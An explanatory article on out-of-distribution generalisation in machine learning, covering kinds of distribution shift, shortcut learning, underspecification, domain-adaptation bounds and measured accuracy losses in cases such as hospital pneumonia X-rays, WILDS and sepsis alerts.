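# Out-of-distribution generalisation: why machine learning models fail on new populations, and the case of age estimators

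## What does it mean to generalise out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that follow a different pattern from the data it learned from. A machine learning model is a program that uses a rule, which an algorithm fitted to examples, to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into an age or a blood sample into a diagnosis. Those examples tend to come from wherever data were easy to get, such as one hospital, one country or one collection of pictures. The people who later depend on the model often live somewhere else, and their data look different.

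A distribution is how often each kind of input and each correct answer occurs in a body of data. Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. A domain is a single source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a photo collection.

### What a test score can support

Developers start with a set of examples, each pairing an input x with its correct answer y. They also choose a loss, a number that grows with the error. For an age estimator, the loss is the gap in years between estimate and truth; for a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training examples. A low average does not by itself show that the model will work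 on new cases. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a program could memorise every training example and look up the answers. It would score perfectly in training but have to guess on any new case. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the test set, and measure the model's error on them.

When a fixed classifier is tested on n fresh cases, the standard deviation of its measured error rate is at most the square root of 0.25/n. This limit is one percentage point for 2,500 cases and half a point for 10,000. With 10,000 cases, the measured error rate is therefore within one point, or two standard deviations, of the true rate with about 95% confidence. A calculation that avoids large-sample approximations gives roughly 15,000 cases for the same precision and confidence. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that the guarantee is much weaker if a team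 tries twenty models on the same test set and keeps the best scorer, because one of the twenty may look good by luck.

The guarantee also requires the test cases to be a random sample of the population in question. Most developers get their test set by splitting one dataset at random, which meets this requirement only for the population that dataset came from. Ten thousand cases from a hospital in Edinburgh give a precise estimate of the error rate for that hospital's patients, but put no limit on the error rate in Lagos.

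### The formal definition

Write P(x, y) for the distribution of the training data and Q(x, y) for the distribution that the model meets in use. The risk of a model f is its expected loss, that is, the average loss over endlessly many cases from a given distribution:

R(f; P) = expected value of loss(f(x), y), with (x, y) from P

R(f; Q) = expected value of loss(f(x), y), with (x, y) from Q

A test set from the training source estimates R(f; P), but the expected loss when people use the model is R(f; Q). A model f generalises out of distribution if R(f; Q) is low even though f was not trained on data from Q. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) poses the problem this way, as finding the model with the lowest expected loss under a test distribution that differs from the training one.

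Nobody can solve that problem for every possible Q. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a simple proof. Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs has 2% errors under P, and that under Q the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The model then has 98% errors, and nothing in the new pictures would reveal the change. This deliberately absurd example shows why anyone who claims that a model generalises must say which changes they have in mind. Yu and colleagues therefore include limits on the type and degree of shift in the problem statement. They add that a model is unlikely to handle all shifts at once, even among those it could reasonably handle.

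One way to define out-of-distribution generalisation is to specify a family of distributions that the model might meet and judge the model by its highest risk on any of them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) adopts this definition but acknowledges that it has many caveats. If the probability of each deployment is known, the model can also be judged by its average risk across deployments. However, if a model fails badly at one hospital out of ten, its average risk may still be low, even though its worst-case risk is high.

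Theorists have also tried to bound the risk under Q by the risk under P plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), earlier bounds measured only the change in the inputs and combined the rest into a joint error term, so researchers had no rigorous way to quantify a change in the relation between inputs and answers on real data. The paper proposes a bound whose parts researchers can estimate from samples. Those samples would have to include some correct answers from the new population, because inputs alone cannot reveal a change like the one in the example of the swapped cats and dogs.

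### Four kinds of shift

P(x, y) factors in two ways, as P(x) times P(y given x) and as P(y) times P(x given y), and the usual names for shifts follow from these factors. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y given x) is how often each answer is correct for that kind of input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x given y) is what the inputs look like for a given answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on software that handles human language, defines four kinds of shift by the factor that changes.

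| Kind of shift | Training data | Data in use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) · P(y given x) | Q(x) · P(y given x) |
| Label shift | P(y) · P(x given y) | Q(y) · P(x given y) |
| Concept shift | P(x) · P(y given x) | P(x) · Q(y given x) |
| Subpopulation shift | groups mixed in shares a₁, a₂, … | the same groups in shares b₁, b₂, … |

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer stays the same. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may then have to classify cartoons, where a drawing of a cat should still be labelled "cat". Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, as when a disease produces the same symptoms at two hospitals but is more common at one.

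*Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates concept shift with a map of the names Americans use for soft drinks. The names vary by region, so the right label for the same drink depends on the region. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a more serious example from medicine. Doctors might once have labelled patchy patterns in chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia, but after 2020 they might label the same patterns as COVID-19 pneumonia.

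Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. It happens, for example, when a London newspaper, which writes mostly in British English, installs a spelling checker trained on text that was 90% American and 10% British English.

The kinds of shift in the table can overlap. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, construct a case in which the inputs of two classes never overlap, and a change in class frequency meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. Subpopulation shift can also alter any of the factors, depending on how the groups differ. Causal direction can help determine which description fits. Label shift is the natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the answer.

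### A worked example of pure label shift

A medical test can illustrate a single shift. The test is positive for 90% of people who are ill (90% sensitivity) and negative for 90% of people who are healthy (90% specificity). Its makers try it in a specialist clinic where half the people are ill. A screening programme then adopts it for a population where 5% are ill. The illness looks the same in both places, and only its frequency differs.

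| Per 1,000 people | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 855 |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 90% | 32% |

In the clinic, 450 of 500 positive results are right. In the screening programme, 45 of 140 are. The healthy group has grown from 500 to 950, so its 10% of false alarms now outnumbers the true cases two to one. With p for the share of people who are ill, the general formula is

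share of positives that are correct = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

González and colleagues explain that the rates of true and false positives stay fixed after such a move because P(x given y) stays fixed. P(y given x), the probability of illness given what the test measured, changes, so a model that reports probabilities needs recalibration before anyone can rely on them in the new population.

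Whether the test has generalised depends on the loss. If the loss counts every mistake as 1, the risk is 0.10 in both the clinic and the screening population, so generalisation is perfect. But a doctor who learned in the clinic that a positive result means nine-to-one odds of illness would now be wrong about roughly two in three patients who test positive. Accuracy stays at 90% under this label shift only because the test's sensitivity and specificity are equal. With 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, accuracy would be 90% in the clinic and 85.5% in the screening population. How much a low risk means also depends on what the loss measures, since a "test" that declared everyone in the screening population healthy would be 95% accurate.

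### Why a new population brings several shifts at once

In practice, moving a model to a new setting usually changes more than one factor. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented but plausible case. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works well in the hospital that developed it and poorly in another. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's. Accuracy hardly improves, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. If the new monitor reads high, a given reading belongs to a healthier patient than before, so the relation between readings and illness has changed as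 well as the distribution of readings. The solution would have been to recalibrate the measurements, since reweighting could not correct for the difference between monitors.

The same authors sort the causes of shift into changes in who the patients are, in how institutions select, treat and record them, and in what the terms mean. All three can occur when a model is moved from hospital wards to family doctors. The patients are earlier in the course of their disease, and fewer are seriously ill. Their body mass index may be based on self-reported weight, whereas the ward used a scale. If some years have passed, the definition of the diagnosis may also have changed, as it did when the official criteria for sepsis switched from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. Butler and colleagues judge such joint shifts to be "more common than not in healthcare".

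The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, holds out one filming location at a time for testing. The split was meant to vary the look of the scenes, but it also changes how often each activity occurs, so covariate and label shift occur together. Moving an age estimator from an archive of studio portraits to teenagers' phone cameras would likewise change both the ages and the picture quality. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports criticism that assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift is insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a form of shift that covers both jointly, for numerical answers as well as categories. He says the two assumptions remain popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but these qualities don't make them true of a given population.

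### Adaptation, detection and fairness

Domain adaptation differs from out-of-distribution generalisation in what data the developers have from the place of use. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), transfer learning uses labelled data from the place of use, domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from there, and domain generalisation uses none. A hospital that adjusts a purchased model with last month's patient records, without the diagnoses, is doing domain adaptation. A firm that trains a model on data from several hospitals and supplies it to one it has never dealt with is attempting domain generalisation. The firm's task is harder, and good results from the adapting hospital are no evidence that the firm will succeed.

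Out-of-distribution detection aims instead to identify unfamiliar inputs so that the model can withhold a prediction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish. Most work on detection concerns new categories like this, a change called "semantic shift" or sometimes "label shift". This use of "label shift" is unrelated to the changed rate of illness in the medical test. Detection can serve as a safeguard, but it would not have helped in that screening programme, where each patient individually looked like patients the clinic had already tested.

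Researchers disagree about when a model should generalise to an unfamiliar input and when the input should be rejected. The common view is that a model should handle any covariate shift, and that detectors should focus on new categories. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model might be limited to inputs like those in its training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts leave the question without a sensible answer, even though the list of possible answers is the same. For example, a person in a photograph too dark to show their face still has an age, but no estimator should be expected to find it. The argument is persuasive for inputs that have lost the necessary information, but it doesn't justify rejecting every group of people missing from the training data.

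A model can be unfair, in the sense of treating groups unequally, without any distribution shift. For example, a model might err on 5% of one group and 20% of another, in a population where the groups make up 90% and 10%. Its overall error is then 6.5% in both testing and use. If the group shares are reversed in use, the overall error rises to 18.5%, even though the error rate for each group is unchanged. Yu and colleagues warn of this case, in which groups that were a minority in training dominate the data in use. A model can also generalise badly while treating groups equally, as when it loses fifteen points of accuracy for every group.

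### Relative to a training set, and a matter of degree

Whether a picture or patient is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-C, a well-known test for image classifiers, consists of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. When it appeared, this damage was out-of-distribution for models trained on the usual datasets. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that training sets scraped from the web already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of the ImageNet-C damage is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on them. These models' high scores may therefore mean that they generalise better, or only that their training included the test conditions.

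Researchers have tried to distinguish generalisation from earlier exposure to similar images. *LAION-C* tests models on six kinds of distortion designed to be new even to those trained on web-scale data, and finds that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead filters a large web collection used for training down to natural photographs, so that drawings and other renditions become unfamiliar again. It concludes that web-scale training had created only an illusion of generalisation. The results are compatible because distortion and artistic style are different shifts, but the filtering experiment tests more directly whether earlier success came from exposure.

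Some sources absent from training differ more from the training data than others. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) compares a new source with weighted mixtures of the training sources, up to a tolerance, instead of labelling every unseen source out-of-distribution. By that standard, a town whose residents are a different blend of two populations already in the training data may not count as out-of-distribution.

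Distance from the training data does not fully predict a model's error either. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested large models that predict how physical systems evolve, using a five-by-five grid of conditions that varied the scale of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting state. It compared each model's error in each unfamiliar cell with its error in the cells its training had covered. Changes of scale most clearly worsened the predictions, but the error rose sharply, held steady or even fell depending on the equations and the direction of the change.

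## Why can a model pass its test and fail on a new population?

A test set from the same source as the training data measures how often a model is right on that source's data, but not what its right answers depend on. The model may use a cue that works only in data from that source. Its training data may contain no examples of inputs that are common elsewhere. It may be one of many models that score equally well on the test but disagree on other data. Or the correct answer for the same input may be different in the new population. These causes often combine, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

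### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed the original test, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape. Similarly, most photographs of cows show grass, and networks trained on them can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

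*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a shortcut of this kind in medical data. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The researchers trained a standard image network on NIH data, Mount Sinai data and the two combined, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both training and test data.

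They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
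| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other's hospital. Both also scored lower at Indiana, but those drops could be due to chance. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that set.

The difference in pneumonia rates explains the gap. In the pooled test set, about nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of those without it came from NIH. A network could therefore correctly order roughly three-quarters of the pairs that make up the AUC just by recognising the hospitals. Zech and colleagues checked this with a model that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network did on its own hospital's patients.

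A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

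To test whether the network exploited such differences, the researchers built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 at Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut inflated the test score. The evidence that it harmed performance at Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score at Indiana, so pooling the data may still have been the better choice, even though the pooled test result was misleading.

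Current medical models still encode which hospital an image came from. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 large networks that were pretrained on tissue images and that other developers use as the basis for diagnostic software. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the networks' internal description of an image, with a balanced accuracy (the average over hospitals) of 91% to 100%. In seven of the 20 networks, a typical image lay closer to images of a different kind of tissue from the same hospital than to images of the same kind from another hospital.

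*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in classifying cancers to images of other cancer types from the same hospital, which suggests that the hospital signature affects a network's diagnoses and is not just encoded in the network. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a similar weakness in a general-purpose model, which used pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads as a cue when asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Further training can weaken such dependence, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports greater robustness across hospitals for every model it tested.

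### Inputs the training data never covered

A model can also fail without any misleading cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, so it doesn't penalise any output for kinds of input that are missing from those examples. The model's output for such inputs depends on its form and on what it learned from other inputs.

Suppose children grow six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, from 102 to 138 cm. A straight line fitted to their heights is accurate at every age in the data, so it also passes a test on a random sample of other children in that age range. For a thirty-year-old, the same line predicts a height of 258 cm. The true relation between age and height is the same for everyone, so this is pure covariate shift. Adding more children of the same ages would make the line more precise but would not correct this error.

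A model can also fail on groups that are rare in its training data, and the test may miss this because a test set from the same source has few examples of them too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a model for skin conditions on about 4,100 images, of which only 109 showed skin of type V, the second darkest of six. With so few images, the measured accuracy for that type can easily be nine percentage points too high or too low. A serious failure on that skin type would hardly change the overall score and could go unnoticed.

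Very large training sets shrink these gaps but do not close them. In the 2026 study of physics models described earlier, large pretrained networks often did worse under conditions their training had not covered. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models trained in the same way from different random starting points. The models' predictions came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. This is indirect evidence about new populations, but it fits the idea that training data determine a model's behaviour less where examples are scarce.

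### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test but differ in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the best possible test score requires a shortcut. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image may lack, so a model that uses them will score higher, and every well-trained model should end up with the same flaw. When the procedure is underspecified, a sound model may score just as well as a flawed one, and which one the developers get depends on chance.

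Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days both grow at 0.2 per day, so their early curves are identical. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the ten-day disease, and under 5% at the peak of the two-day disease.

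The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common neural network for classifying images, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one pretrained on 300 million images. The copies of each model differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values. The researchers compared the copies on the standard test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs. One of the stress tests, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

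| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies' scores differed more than twenty times as much as on the standard test. A copy's standard score was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged images. But the spread between copies was small compared with the average loss. A lucky seed might gain a few points on pixelated images, while the copies lost an average of 56. Underspecification therefore explains why the copies differ, but most of the loss must have causes they share. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that would pass the test, so the true spread may be wider.

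The seed can also determine how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Two of their medical experiments tested models on data from a new source. Ten copies of a network that detects eye damage from diabetes varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The team also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure by choosing different representatives from groups of gene variants that usually occur together. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more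 for non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on British data would have been little better than choosing one at random for non-British participants.

More recently, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found similar accuracy within sets of 100 models that differed in one source of randomness, such as the order of the training examples. The paper warns that models with equal accuracy may still differ in behaviour. Size may reduce these differences in language models, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger ones grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

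### A change in what the input means

Sometimes the correct answer for the same input is different in the new population. This probably happened in the pneumonia study. A program labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present whenever a report mentioned it as a possibility. The labels from NIH and Indiana were stricter, so the same X-ray could count as pneumonia at one hospital and as healthy at another. A model given only the X-ray could not match both sets of labels. Zech and colleagues consider the looser labelling one reason for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate, along with its many patients who were too ill to leave the ward.

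Whether an input's meaning changes between populations can depend on what the input includes. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as X-rays. If most patients with a certain shadow on the lung have a fever at one hospital but not at another, the shadow is stronger evidence of pneumonia at the first. If the model also received the patient's temperature, the relation between its input and the diagnosis might be the same at both hospitals. But if the hospitals define the disease differently, measuring more about the patient won't remove the difference.

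Better image recognition does not solve this problem, because the model may already identify the image's features accurately. The 2026 paper on quantifying covariate and concept shifts points out that such changes are also hard to measure.

### A bound on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, connected several of these causes in one inequality. It applies to yes-or-no classification with a source domain S, which supplies the labelled training data, and a target domain T, where people will use the model. For every model h in a given class of models,

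target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

| Term | What it measures | Data needed | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | how often h is wrong in the source domain | labelled source data | ordinary error, which the usual test measures |
| ½ · d(S, T) | the largest difference between S and T in how often any two models in the class disagree | unlabelled data from both | uncovered inputs, underspecification, shortcuts |
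| λ | the source error plus the target error of the best single model for both | labelled data from both | a change in what the input means |

The divergence d(S, T) concerns disagreement because two models can agree throughout the source domain and still disagree in the target domain, as the position rule and the shape rule do in the star-and-moon task. The ResNet-50 copies show a similar pattern, although they choose among many categories and the theorem covers only two. On the objects that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures.

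The proof takes three steps. Call the best single model for both domains g.

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of g plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and g disagree in the target domain at most ½ · d(S, T) more often than in the source domain.
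3. In the source domain, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of g together make λ.

The swapped cat and dog labels show what λ does. The pictures are the same in both domains, so the divergence is zero. But any model that is right about a picture in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so every model's two errors add up to 1, and λ = 1. With a source error of 0.02, the bound is 1.02, which is above the true target error of 0.98.

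Developers can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. The hospital classifier was almost never wrong on NIH and Mount Sinai, so half the divergence between them is close to its maximum of 1 for any class of models that includes such a classifier. The bound then allows any error rate, yet the networks trained at one hospital still did much better than chance at the other. Because the bound is a worst-case limit, it can be far higher than the actual error. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They had too little data for meaningful numerical limits, but training on more distant product types did lead to higher error on clothing reviews.

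Estimating the last term, λ, requires labelled target data, because λ includes an error in the target domain and, as with the swapped labels, nobody can measure that error from inputs alone. The researchers add that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. In their experiment they assumed that λ was small, reasoning that words of praise are positive whatever the product. That is a reasonable judgement about language, but they could not have confirmed it from the unlabelled reviews.

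### What no method can guarantee

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) apply to any method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They concern three assumptions: that the inputs in the two domains are similar, that some model in the class has low error in both, and that the relation between input and answer is unchanged (covariate shift). Earlier work had shown that the first two together are sufficient, even for ordinary training. The new theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If it does, then for any method there are cases where it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the target inputs, however much data it receives.

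For example, suppose a model must predict from a house number whether the household has a dog, and the available models can only split the street at one point and give one answer on each side. The source data cover the odd numbers, where nobody has a dog. The target consists of the even numbers, where either every household has a dog or none does. Odd and even numbers alternate along the street, so the available models can barely separate the two domains, and the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, since no house number occurs in both sets with different answers. But the available data are identical in the two scenarios. Predictions that are right for some share of the even-numbered houses in one scenario are wrong for the same share in the other, so their error must be at least 50% in one of them.

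Correcting for differences in the inputs does not avoid the problem. The same paper describes two tasks that look alike in the available data. Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target population cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

These results show that no method using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee success on every new population. A method that doesn't see target inputs has less information, so it can't guarantee success either. The theorems prove that bad cases exist, not that failure is likely, and the authors note that adaptation works in practice. A guarantee is still possible when the inputs are similar and one model suits both populations, but establishing the second condition requires knowledge of the subject or labelled target data. In the street example,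 a single answer from an even-numbered house would be enough to tell the two scenarios apart.

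## How much accuracy do models lose in new places?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to so large that the model does no better than guessing. The size of the loss depends on how the new data differ from the training data and on which baseline score researchers use for comparison.

### A second test for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new ImageNet test set as similar to the original as possible. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, choosing pictures uploaded in a similar period. They paid online workers to check the pictures under the original instructions. Models from the previous decade were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. The best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet fell from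 56.5% to 44.0%.

With 10,000 pictures, chance explains only about one point of this drop. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against another possible cause, that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the same test set, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Tuning could still have increased every model's drop by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

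Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. At least ten workers had judged whether each picture showed the named object, so the researchers could build three test sets with different levels of agreement.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
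| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Workers' agreement does not fully explain the results, because it averaged 71% for the original pictures, about the same as for the matched set. The researchers could not identify what made the new pictures harder.

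### Ten shifts from real applications

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that might occur in real use. The table shows how models with ordinary training performed on them. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table names another measure, and higher is always better.

| Task | What differs in the new data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
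|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in wildlife photos (F1 score) | cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour in tissue images | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells in images | experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Biological activity of molecules (average precision) | molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxic online comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
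| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Local wealth from satellite images (correlation) | country, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings from review texts | reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Next word in program code | code collection | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large losses, so these gaps are not typical of all shifts. They left out several candidates, including review datasets where a change of product category or year often reduced accuracy only slightly. They also rejected data on police stops in New York, where a model that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places. Training it specifically on those groups or places did not help, so unfamiliar data could not have been the cause.

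The gaps for comments and reviews in the table also don't measure losses from moving a model. In both cases, the in-distribution figure is an average over everyone, while the second figure is for a group or reviewer on which the model does badly. The gap for reviews is about as large among reviewers who were in the training data. By contrast, the difference between regions in the satellite images of land use appeared only when the images also came from later years.

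Comparing accuracy on familiar and new data can misstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the new data may be inherently easier or harder. In the cell images, accuracy was 35.9% on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones, a drop of six points. But a model whose training included some images from the new batches reached 39.8% on those batches, so unfamiliarity lowered accuracy by about ten points. The six-point drop understated this because the new batches contained fewer cells of a difficult type.

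### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, contains ten slides of lymph-node tissue from each of five hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small patches and used equal numbers with and without tumour, so guessing would score 50%. They trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the researchers picked the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive.

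Over ten training runs, average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The runs differed only in random seed, but their accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The 93.2% probably overstates accuracy on new patients at the training hospitals, because it comes from patches on the same slides as the training patches.

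The researchers tested whether the fifth hospital's tissue was simply harder to classify by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The model's unfamiliarity with the tissue therefore explains roughly half the loss, and probably more, because one slide is a small sample.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing,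 to 0.83.

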